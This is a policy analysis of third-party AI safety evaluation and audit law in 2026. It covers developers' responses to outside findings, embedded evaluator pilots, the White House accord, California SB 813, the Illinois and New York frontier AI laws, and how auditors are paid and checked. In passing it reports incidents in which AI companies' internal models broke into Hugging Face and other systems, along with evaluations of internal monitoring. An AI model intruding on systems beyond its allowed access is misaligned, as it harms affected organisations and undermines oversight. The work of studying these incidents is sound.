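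Only a minority of these were warnings that a company could have acted on. Casper and colleagues kept 211 adverse empirical findings, each about an identifiable model or developer, that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for the company's response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%.

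Policymakers weren't much more responsive. Casper and colleagues documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Outsiders can't find a public, attributed repair for 154 of the significant findings (86%). Companies may still have fixed some or all of these problems, so on these figures the share of significant findings that led to a repair could be anywhere between 14% and 100%.

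Companies have legitimate reasons to repair a weakness quietly. Describing it publicly may help attackers exploit other models that still have it. The company may also have already found the problem itself, so it would have no reason to credit anyone else. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to those it runs under its own safety framework, so it could fairly argue that it often finds problems first. A company might also address a dozen separate findings with one general safeguard, without naming any of them.

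In September 2026, OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay protects the public from attackers, but it may also mean that outsiders only ever learn of a problem and its repair at the same time.

Blame avoidance could produce the same silence. A company that thanks an outsider for finding a dangerous flaw also admits that it missed the flaw, perhaps in a model that millions of people were using. Its lawyers might prefer a fix that nobody connects with the report. So the 86% is consistent with a company that ignores warnings, but also with one that acts on every warning and stays quiet to avoid blame.

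The companies could settle much of this by publishing a list of significant findings with the date and nature of each repair. Researchers could also adapt the back-checks used in Gujarat by repeating a random sample of the 154 tests on the developers' current models. They would learn which problems nobody had successfully repaired two years later, but not whether the report was the reason the others had disappeared.

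The study is also limited as evidence of why developers buy evaluations. Many of the evaluators may not have been invited, as with METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen, and a company may reasonably give an unsolicited paper less attention than a report it requested. Reports that stayed private are missing from the study. Splitting the 179 findings by whether the developer invited the evaluator would help. If developers responded to invited work at a much higher rate, that would suggest they invite evaluators in order to learn from them.

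Even if every company had fixed every problem without saying so, the lack of visible responses would weaken the incentive to fix them. A judge or customer who can't tell which developers repair their models will give all those that allowed outside testing the same protection from blame.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the auditor pledge

Embedded assessments were still an experiment when the attack on Hugging Face became public. Within five months, six large companies had promised the White House they would hire external auditors.

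| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March | METR tests Anthropic's internal monitoring |
| July | OpenAI's internal models break into Hugging Face |
| July and August | METR and Redwood investigate at OpenAI. Anthropic discloses three intrusions by its own models, and a similar one by a Meta model becomes public |
| By 12 September | Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's Sam Altman, commit to embedded evaluators |
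| 18 September | Evaluators and academics publish minimum conditions |
| 29 September | The White House announces an accord with AI companies |
| 13 to 16 November | Transluce and OpenAI announce the embedded pilots |
| 3 December | Six companies agree to hire an external auditor by 31 December |

The executives posted at almost the same time. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September, already cited posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Charnock and colleagues describe Amodei and Altman as making commitments, but Musk and Nadella only as signalling general support.

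More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce. They wanted evaluators that developers did not own, that had no other significant business with developers, and whose payment did not depend on their findings. They also wanted developers to admit several organisations with different expertise and give them the same access as senior staff who do similar work. They asked for open publication, with redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy, and for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

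Some of the signatories' employers stood to gain access and work from these terms. This doesn't make the terms wrong, and the list is a useful record of what evaluators thought necessary before any of them had signed an agreement under the new pledges. The November pilots fell short of it in several respects. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and it cannot publish any of its results about internal models.

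The White House accord was voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used its launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's four commitments originally had no deadlines. These were added on 3 December, after officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

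### Blame, risk or the threat of regulation

The timing of the September promises is consistent with blame avoidance. METR's visit to Anthropic in March was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for another, and the heads of the two companies made their public promises only after a summer of embarrassing incidents. If they had only wanted to learn about their systems, METR's discoveries in March would have been a good reason to invite more evaluators in April.

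The choice of subjects is consistent with a wish to learn, since a company that only wanted a certificate could have bought an evaluation less likely to expose its faults. OpenAI largely had outsiders look for the defects that the scandal had exposed. It let METR and Redwood investigate the incident itself. The November pilots concentrate on models during training and internal use, where the incident arose. METR plans to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

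Government pressure best explains why six companies accepted the deadlines in December. Charnock and colleagues list incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but Google, Nvidia and SpaceX accepted the same deadlines. All six accepted them after a meeting with officials who could have taken other measures. In September, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the administration was already regulating AI through a secret framework for deciding which frontier models companies could release. A company facing officials with that much discretion has reason to look cooperative. OpenAI also presented its November pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's more demanding promise of 12 September.

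Competition probably mattered as well. Embedded evaluators take up staff time and see trade secrets, and a developer will accept them more readily if its rivals do the same. Amodei wanted outsiders to verify a slowdown, which would be of little use if only one company took part. Once he had made his promise, any executive who stayed silent risked standing out, as in Scharfstein and Stein's account of herding.

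The publicity, the danger and the political pressure all rose in the same few months, so the sequence of events can't isolate one motive, but it does suggest that different motives shaped different decisions. The incidents turned a small experiment into a commitment, and the government gave the companies a common deadline. Neither fully explains why the deadline is for hiring an auditor and not for receiving a report. A company can meet it by signing a contract on the last day of the year, which would suit a company that wanted protection from blame and also an official who wanted something to announce.

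The contracts could provide better evidence in 2027. If the companies that suffered incidents give their auditors much more access than Nvidia or SpaceX does, their experience of the risk probably had an effect. The pledge will look more like shared protection from blame if all six companies buy the same short review from the same firm.

### What a buyer of cover would refuse

A developer that only wanted to avoid blame would have good reason to keep embedded evaluators out. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues cite the case as a warning that evaluators may come to hold records that a court can demand. They add that, while assessments remain voluntary, a well-intentioned developer that takes part may run legal and reputational risks that others avoid by staying out. This resembles the position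 of New York employers with a bad impact ratio, except that these developers took part.

They have also allowed damaging reports. METR published the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring and, in November, an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concerns that the leading companies were getting close to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. Anthropic could hardly have expected such a report to protect it.

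METR and Redwood had first planned to visit for two days, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could clarify questions and address gaps in earlier drafts, which brought the total to six days. A buyer who wanted a quick document to keep on file would not have done this. The investigation still had serious limits, because the evaluators couldn't get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

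Outside tests also lead to changes in models. Brundage and colleagues, for example, reported repairs made after government testing. Companies' public responses to 25 of the findings in Casper's study also count against the idea that companies use evaluations as cover, because in each response a company acknowledged that an outsider had been right.

Developers agreed to all of these evaluations, so the examples may not be typical. Charnock and colleagues warn that one-off reviews may suffer from selection, because a developer may be more willing to commission one when it expects good news. A company can also gain from a moderately bad report, because readers will then find its later good ones easier to believe. Neither possibility explains the November report on Anthropic very well. The simplest explanation is that the company accepted scrutiny it could not fully control.

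### Whether evaluators lend legitimacy

Outside evaluators could make it easier for a company to keep building dangerous systems. During an evaluation, the company can assure politicians that independent experts are checking its work, and it can go on training larger models without waiting for their findings. On this view, even an honest evaluator does harm, because her reputation reassures people about a process she has no power to stop.

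Some of the criticism in autumn 2026 came close to this. Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing. If he is right, the firings could also affect evaluations, because employees who fear for their jobs will tell visiting evaluators less.

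Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, gave NPR more specific objections to OpenAI's pilots. She said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

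The dispute escalated in December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but had accepted them.

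A critic would say that this arrangement lends OpenAI legitimacy. If one of its models causes an accident in 2027, the company's lawyers can tell a jury that six specialists from Apollo spent four months inside the company, and the jury may not care about the caveats in their findings.

Evaluators respond that they can publish the limits of their evaluations themselves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo publicly criticised its client less than three weeks after announcing the work. An evaluation gives a developer little protection from blame if the evaluator has called it too narrow, because opposing lawyers can quote that criticism too.

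The evaluators themselves have not claimed that their presence is enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The signatories of the September letter called it a complement to broader oversight, and Transluce wrote much the same about its pilot. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) adds that even generous access would not guarantee useful results.

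Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if evaluators refused to take part. If the companies would train the same models anyway, a boycott would mainly leave weaknesses like those in Anthropic's monitoring undiscovered. If a boycott would embarrass the companies or push legislators to act, evaluators who take part give up that chance. Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let credible evaluators in, but he insisted that the pilots did not keep Altman's promise.

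METR's November report, an outside evaluation, added to the demand for regulation, which is some evidence against the critics. But this is only one case, and METR had something alarming to report. An inconclusive evaluation might have a different effect. The radiology experiment doesn't show whether it would, because it didn't test what happens when the AI gives no clear answer.

An evaluator unhappy with its terms can leave, which would deprive the developer of a respected name and invite awkward questions. But OpenAI has four assessors, so three would remain if Apollo left. The signatories of the September letter asked for several evaluators so that developers would hear different views, but having several also makes each one easier for a developer to lose.

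## What legislators and regulators seek from audit laws

OpenAI can refuse to improve the terms on which its evaluators work. A legislature can impose terms on every developer, including what auditors may see and who reads their reports. It can also decide how much a clean audit protects a company in court. Drafts of an audit bill differ in how they combine inspection with protection, so the positions people took on them are some evidence of which of the two they wanted. That evidence is imperfect, since lobbyists use whatever arguments they think will work.

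### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813, by the California state senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a proposal to offer legal protection in exchange for inspection. The state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, and companies could voluntarily have an AI model or application certified. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March version would have given anyone sued over an injury or property damage from a certified system an affirmative defence, except in cases of intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true.

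The committee's staff imagined a company that puts certified self-driving software in its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The new version covered only developers and gave them a rebuttable presumption of due care, meaning that a court would assume they had taken reasonable care unless the other side rebutted that assumption with evidence. For example, if a certified medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and the patient sued its developer, the patient could overcome the presumption with an email showing that engineers knew about the error and released the chatbot anyway.

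This protection may have been weak. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness in any case, and the amended wording let them overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption would probably have mattered most early in a lawsuit, when the patient had not yet seen the developer's internal documents and had little evidence. It would not have helped against claims that don't depend on carelessness, such as some claims over defective products.

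The judiciary committee approved the amended bill 10–0, but the appropriations committee held it back in May, according to Plural's *SB 813* (2025). By January 2026, McNerney had rewritten it so that a new state commission would designate the verifiers. The provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included any protection in court. In July he agreed to add a sentence about lawsuits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments in August removed the commission and the safety standards it was to write. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the reduced bill on 9 September 2026.

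| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional | Any defendant |
| May 2025 | Court presumes reasonable care until it finds evidence against it | The developer |
| January 2026 | None listed | Nobody |
| September 2026 (law) | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim | Either side |

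The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not require companies to have an audit. A judge or jury can give a demanding audit more weight than a lenient one. The March 2025 version would not have allowed this, because every certificate gave the same defence.

But the clause doesn't require anyone to consider how demanding the audit was. It makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed" under a standard identified through the law. This applies whatever the auditor found and whether or not the state had designated that auditor. The law also defines an AI audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could do that largely by reviewing documents, the kind of work Power criticised.

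### Who wanted which version

In 2025, Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies, opposed SB 813, as did several child-safety and technology-policy groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, also opposed the bill, although it offered their members near-immunity. Its supporters were 21 individuals and Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored it.

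Fathom had its own interest in the law it sponsored. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers, so it would have been selling certificates whose value came partly from that law. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom stresses that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. Profit is therefore not an obvious motive, though a non-profit can still want influence and jobs for its staff.

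The consumer lawyers objected to the shield itself. They argued that a company could already tell a court it had met a respected standard, and that the court could decide how much weight to give this. They also argued that injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards turned out to be poor. The final law is close to what these lawyers described as existing practice. They were still listed as opponents in January 2026, but by July neither they nor the child-safety groups that had written against the shield were on the list. Their absence is what one would expect if the shield had been their main complaint, though the bill had changed in other ways too.

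TechNet opposed the bill both with and without the shield. In the 2025 letters that the committee's staff quoted, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce objected to the inspection, citing vague terms, certifiers chosen for their independence from industry, and "overly academic" approaches to safety. If technology companies had wanted protection on any terms, their associations should have welcomed the 2025 bill. The companies may have wanted protection through an auditor they could influence, or they may have preferred no state scheme at all.

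The business groups' other arguments are hard to reconcile. In a letter about a related bill, four groups, including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce, wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and professional rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this a likely reason every audit mandate in the state had failed so far. Yet TechNet then opposed a version of SB 813 that would have created standards, because it wanted international standards bodies to write them. Those bodies may take years, and no company has to have an audit in the meantime.

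The clearest reference to blame avoidance came from an opponent, the Business Software Alliance. Its *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (August 2026) warned that telling courts to consider audits could press companies to "obtain audits defensively". The alliance wanted the law to state that nobody could use the absence of an audit to establish negligence. McNerney's bill offered narrower protection, ruling out liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, so a plaintiff's lawyer can still try to argue that a careful company would have had an audit.

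The alliance opposed the bill and had reason to exaggerate its costs, but its prediction matches the spread of defensive scans among American neurosurgeons. An audit law can create demand for audits as protection from blame even if it grants no immunity, as long as buyers think a jury will notice a missing audit.

### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet a condition, such as passing an audit. Both 2025 versions of SB 813 would have created one. Supporters of safe harbours point out that a company with something to hide can decline a voluntary audit. A legislature that can't or won't compel audits therefore has to give companies a reason to accept them, and protection from lawsuits costs the state little.

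Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, described the exchange in Axios' *Bill spotlight*. A company would prove that it met a higher standard of care in one area, such as children's safety, and in return would face less legal risk. He argued that the public would gain because certified systems would be safer than the industry norm. In an open letter on the merits of SB 813, a group of academics praised the bill's structure for giving developers an incentive to opt in. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* made a free-market argument that the scheme would make the rules predictable without heavy regulation, but warned legislators against deciding too early who may certify good faith.

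The low take-up of New York City's bias audits lends this argument some support, since a safe harbour might have persuaded more employers to publish their audits.

Whether a safe harbour makes people safer depends on which companies respond to it. In the earlier invented example, the chance of harm was 10% with no audit, 9% with a weak audit and 1% with an accurate one. If certificates require only a weak audit, each company that would otherwise have bought no audit lowers its chance of causing harm by 1 percentage point, while each company that switches from an accurate audit to a cheaper, weak one raises its chance by 8 points. The safe harbour would then reduce harm overall only if it attracted more than eight new buyers for every company that switched. If certificates required an accurate audit, each new buyer would lower its chance of causing harm by 9 points, and companies already buying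 accurate audits could not qualify with a cheaper one.

### The case against it

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff argued that immunity would remove the reason to keep looking for problems. Once a developer held a certificate, further testing would cost money and bring no legal benefit. A company that merely used the system would have a reason to avoid learning about its dangers, because it would be liable only if intent were proven.

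Certifiers would also compete for customers, which the staff thought could start a race to the bottom. The evidence from New York's emissions garages supports this concern. The bill addressed it by letting the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation, for instance if a system it had certified caused significant harm. That would give certifiers good reason to be careful, but only if serious accidents happened soon enough and someone traced them to the certificate. Certifiers would also have to audit their own independence from the AI industry.

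A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity pointed out that a developer could keep its protection even while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate, because the defence applied if the system held a certificate when the injury happened.

A safe harbour would reward weak audits more when lawsuits account for more of a company's loss from blame. In the model with equal fees, the weak audit became cheaper once the shield exceeded 0.8. A complete defence against lawsuits would by itself provide a shield of 0.85 if they made up 85% of the loss, but only 0.5 if they made up half, in which case the buyer would still prefer the accurate audit. A well-known consumer company may lose more from angry customers than from damages, so a safe harbour would distort its choice less than a little-known supplier's.

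Both sides also had to guess how courts would behave without a safe harbour. The consumer lawyers trusted judges and juries to tell good audits from bad ones. The experiments on blame give limited support for that trust, since people used accuracy figures when they had them but also spared principals from blame when they had delegated to someone powerless.

### Illinois and the developer's own promises

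Illinois required audits without offering developers any protection in exchange. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. From 2028, each must also hire an auditor every year.

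The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the law, said that a company could promise to do four things and do all four, and the auditor would confirm it, but the model could still be dangerous.

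The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine, and the auditor's report on the breach goes on the company's website within 30 days. A framework full of phrases like "where feasible" is much harder to break. The fines are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, or 0.2% and 0.6% of the smallest revenue the law covers. Only the state's attorney general can seek them.

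Under Illinois's Act, developers choose and pay their auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. California's law has a similar rule on fees. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bias, but an auditor can still hope to be hired again. New York's garages tried to please their customers even though their prices were fixed. Illinois requires auditors to have access to technical expertise in frontier safety, but does not license them, limit how long they can serve one client or subject them to the Act's fines.

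The law is demanding in other respects. The auditor gets unredacted access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must list any conflicts of interest, the methods used and the information reviewed, and a lead auditor must sign it. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the published copy, but must describe, as far as is safe, what kind of material it removed and why.

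The Act leaves other legal duties and remedies unchanged, so a clean report gives no immunity. A developer could still show the report to a jury, which would have to work out that "substantially complied" refers to the developer's own rules.

### What survived in New York

As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require developers to have an audit, although Dougherty reported that it required a single independent audit once a developer became large enough. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which replaced the original provisions, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it had used none.

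An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required auditors, but the requirement was dropped before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California also dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. An earlier draft would have required annual audits and sent the results to the attorney general. In both states, legislators apparently cared more about passing a law than about keeping the audits in it.

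The amended RAISE Act has one provision directly about blame, under which nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a catastrophe. Someone thought this defence worth stating explicitly, although developers probably already had it.

In May 2026, the RAISE Act's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, tried to bring audits back. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require a verifier to check annually whether each developer had followed its framework. The verifier would also have to identify where the framework was too vague to check and where the company's public statements contradicted the findings. From 2029, developers could choose only verifiers accredited by the state. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary.

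### A federal draft

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which is published for comment before a bill is formally introduced. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers, set rules on their conflicts of interest and discipline those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a verifier twice a year.

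The draft would have verifiers assess whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. That addresses Wisor's complaint but requires far more judgement from the verifier. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law required equivalent audits and incident reports.

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | New York S. 10373 | Great American AI Act |
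| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Law | Law | Bill introduced in May 2026 | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| How often | Voluntary | Every year from 2028 | Every year | Twice a year |
| What the auditor checks | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | Compliance with the framework, and how clear it is | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate |
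| Who can be the auditor | Anyone, though the state will designate some | Any competent firm without a financial interest | State-accredited firms from 2029 | Federally licensed firms |

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. The law made audits compulsory and gave developers no legal protection, so their support counts against the idea that they back audits only to protect themselves. TechNet objected that without national standards, private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations".

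The companies may also support the law out of self-interest. Both already give outsiders access, so a mandate would burden them less than a rival that doesn't. A check against their own frameworks is also milder than many alternatives. OpenAI's representative told Illinois senators that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction. A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer three similar laws to fifty different ones. Support for this law doesn't show what either company wants from liability law, since it can pursue that in separate bills.

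Anthropic has asked for more than Illinois requires. In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators publish their disagreements with the developer, and it suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one company. A developer that wanted audits to protect itself from blame would have little reason to propose these terms. But the rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and each developer would still engage its own evaluator.

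A trade association's position is a poor guide to what its members want. The Business Software Alliance opposed California's voluntary scheme, SB 813, while OpenAI, one of its members, was supporting Illinois's compulsory one, SB 315. SB 315 covers a handful of rich developers, but SB 813 could matter to any company sued over AI, including alliance members such as Workday.

### Officials who might be blamed

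Legislators who delegate AI checks to private verifiers also pass on some of the blame if the checks fail. This is the agency strategy that Hood and his colleagues described. Governments do something similar when they appoint an independent inquiry after a crisis. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity influenced whether British governments appointed inquiries between 1984 and 2003.

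If audit laws followed the same pattern, legislators would pass them when AI was in the news. SB 813 partly fits, since it stalled in 2025 and then passed its last Senate vote 37 to 0 in August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Sen. Jerry McNerney mentioned that week's news about dangerous AI systems in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But by then the bill had also lost most of what people disliked about it. Illinois's legislature passed its stricter law in May, before the attack.

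SB 813 contains two disclaimers that publishing the scheme's criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. One is in the law itself, and the agency that runs the scheme must display the other prominently on its website. An official could quote either one to deflect blame after an accident. The disclaimers also warn customers, who could easily mistake a state-designated verifier's report for the state's approval.

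California is still open to some blame because it vouches for the verifiers it designates. Designation means that the agency thinks they have "demonstrated expertise", so if a designated verifier passes a disastrous system, people can fairly ask why the state chose it. The judiciary committee's staff wrote that because the 2025 bill made both the company and the developer immune, the only party left to hold responsible might be the attorney general, who had designated the certifier. Combining delegation with immunity could therefore have brought more blame on an official.

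A simpler explanation for using private verifiers is that the state can't do the work itself. Several groups doubted that the attorney general had the money or technical knowledge to assess certifiers, let alone AI models. The Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint about the seven-member commission that McNerney proposed next. Fathom bases its whole case on the claim that government can't keep pace with AI.

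Money can't be the only obstacle to state inspections, at least in Illinois, which charges developers for the cost of running its law and could in principle have charged them for state inspectors. Hiring experts is harder, because people who can evaluate a frontier model can earn far more at the companies that build them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States employ such people, but an emergency-management agency in Illinois would struggle to compete for them.

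Officials who only lack expertise should still want to use the powers they can handle, such as choosing the auditors, reading their reports and acting on them, while officials who fear blame should prefer to avoid using those powers. The federal draft looks like a response to limited expertise, since it would make officials license the verifiers, review their findings and refer problems for enforcement. The 2025 version of SB 813 looks more like blame avoidance, because it barred the attorney general from changing a certifier's plan. California's retreat from writing its own standards is ambiguous, as the software industry had lobbied against them.

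McNerney and Pritzker also wanted credit, though Weaver's theory holds that politicians care more about avoiding blame. Both contrasted their states' action with the federal government's inaction. An audit law suits politicians with either motive, because they can present it as a landmark when it passes and blame the auditor if something goes wrong.

Illinois's rules on reports also leave it unclear how much officials want to know. Developers must send the state a redacted copy, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The redactions protect trade secrets, but they may also keep officials from ever seeing the most alarming details. Gounardes's bill would let New York's officials inspect the full report on request. If it passes, the number of reports they request will give some indication of how much they want to know.

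## Designing an assurance market that rewards accuracy

Officials, courts, boards and journalists can read an auditor's full report and still not know what the auditor missed. In the model of the shield, a buyer may have reason to pay for an accurate audit only if it protects him from blame better than a weak one does. The people who assign blame therefore need a way to tell how accurate each auditor is, and buyers need to know this before they choose one.

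### Who assigns and pays the auditor

When a developer chooses its own auditor, the auditor can win more work by issuing a false clean report. If a third party assigns auditors instead, most of this incentive disappears. This change was part of the reform in Gujarat that cut false reporting by about 80%.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* contains a detailed plan for doing the same with AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would have a say in running the fund. The plan borrows from the American system for overseeing company auditors, where the law requires audited companies to fund the overseer.

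A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. But members could stop paying if they disliked the reports. Meta partly solved this problem for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, which was enough to fund the board for six years. The board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

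The fees need not be a heavy burden. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the Illinois law, would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit.

Finding enough auditors will be harder. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that specialised evaluation groups had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Suppose five firms can assess a model's biological risks. If one has sold advice to the developer, another audited the developer last year and a third is needed for the back-check, the administrator has only two to choose from. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors and letting people who recently worked for developers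 do narrow technical tasks, but not lead an audit.

An auditor who no longer needs to please the developer may instead try to please the administrator. For example, evaluators whose reports embarrass the government might get less work. Assigning auditors by lot would prevent this, but it could send a cybersecurity specialist to assess biological risks. A lottery among firms qualified for each job would be a reasonable compromise.

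### Back-checks and the size of the penalty

A back-check deters false reports only if the auditor stands to lose more from it than she gains by reporting falsely. Let *G* be the future business that a false clean report earns her, *b* the chance of a back-check and *c* the chance that a back-check catches the false report. The penalty must then exceed

$$\frac{G}{b\,c}$$

Suppose a false clean report earns an auditor 50,000 in future business. If 10% of reports are back-checked and a back-check catches a false report 80% of the time, she faces a penalty 8% of the time, so the penalty must exceed 625,000 to deter her. If she also loses the future business when caught, the threshold falls to 575,000.

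A $625,000 penalty is more than the fee for an audit at the lowest assurance level, and a small non-profit may not have that much to lose. If the most an auditor can lose is $200,000, deterrence requires back-checking about 31% of her audits. Assigning auditors centrally makes deterrence much easier. If it reduces the value of a false clean report to $5,000, a penalty of $62,500 is enough even when only 10% of audits are back-checked. This supports the view of Duflo and her co-authors that the parts of the Gujarat reform depended on each other.

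Repeating one in ten of the cheapest audits in full would add $30,000 to $60,000 to the average cost of each. A back-checker could save money by repeating only the tests that matter most to the conclusion. The pooled-fund plan would set money aside for repeat audits, and neither the funders nor the first evaluator could veto them. Developers have not generally promised anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 25% for third-party replication, because the developer promised only to "work with" outsiders when it thought outside testing necessary.

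Repeating an AI audit is also harder than measuring the gas from a chimney again. A developer may have changed the model, its tools or its safeguards since the first audit, so a different result wouldn't show that the first auditor was wrong. To make the two audits comparable, the developer would have to keep an exact copy of what the first auditor tested.

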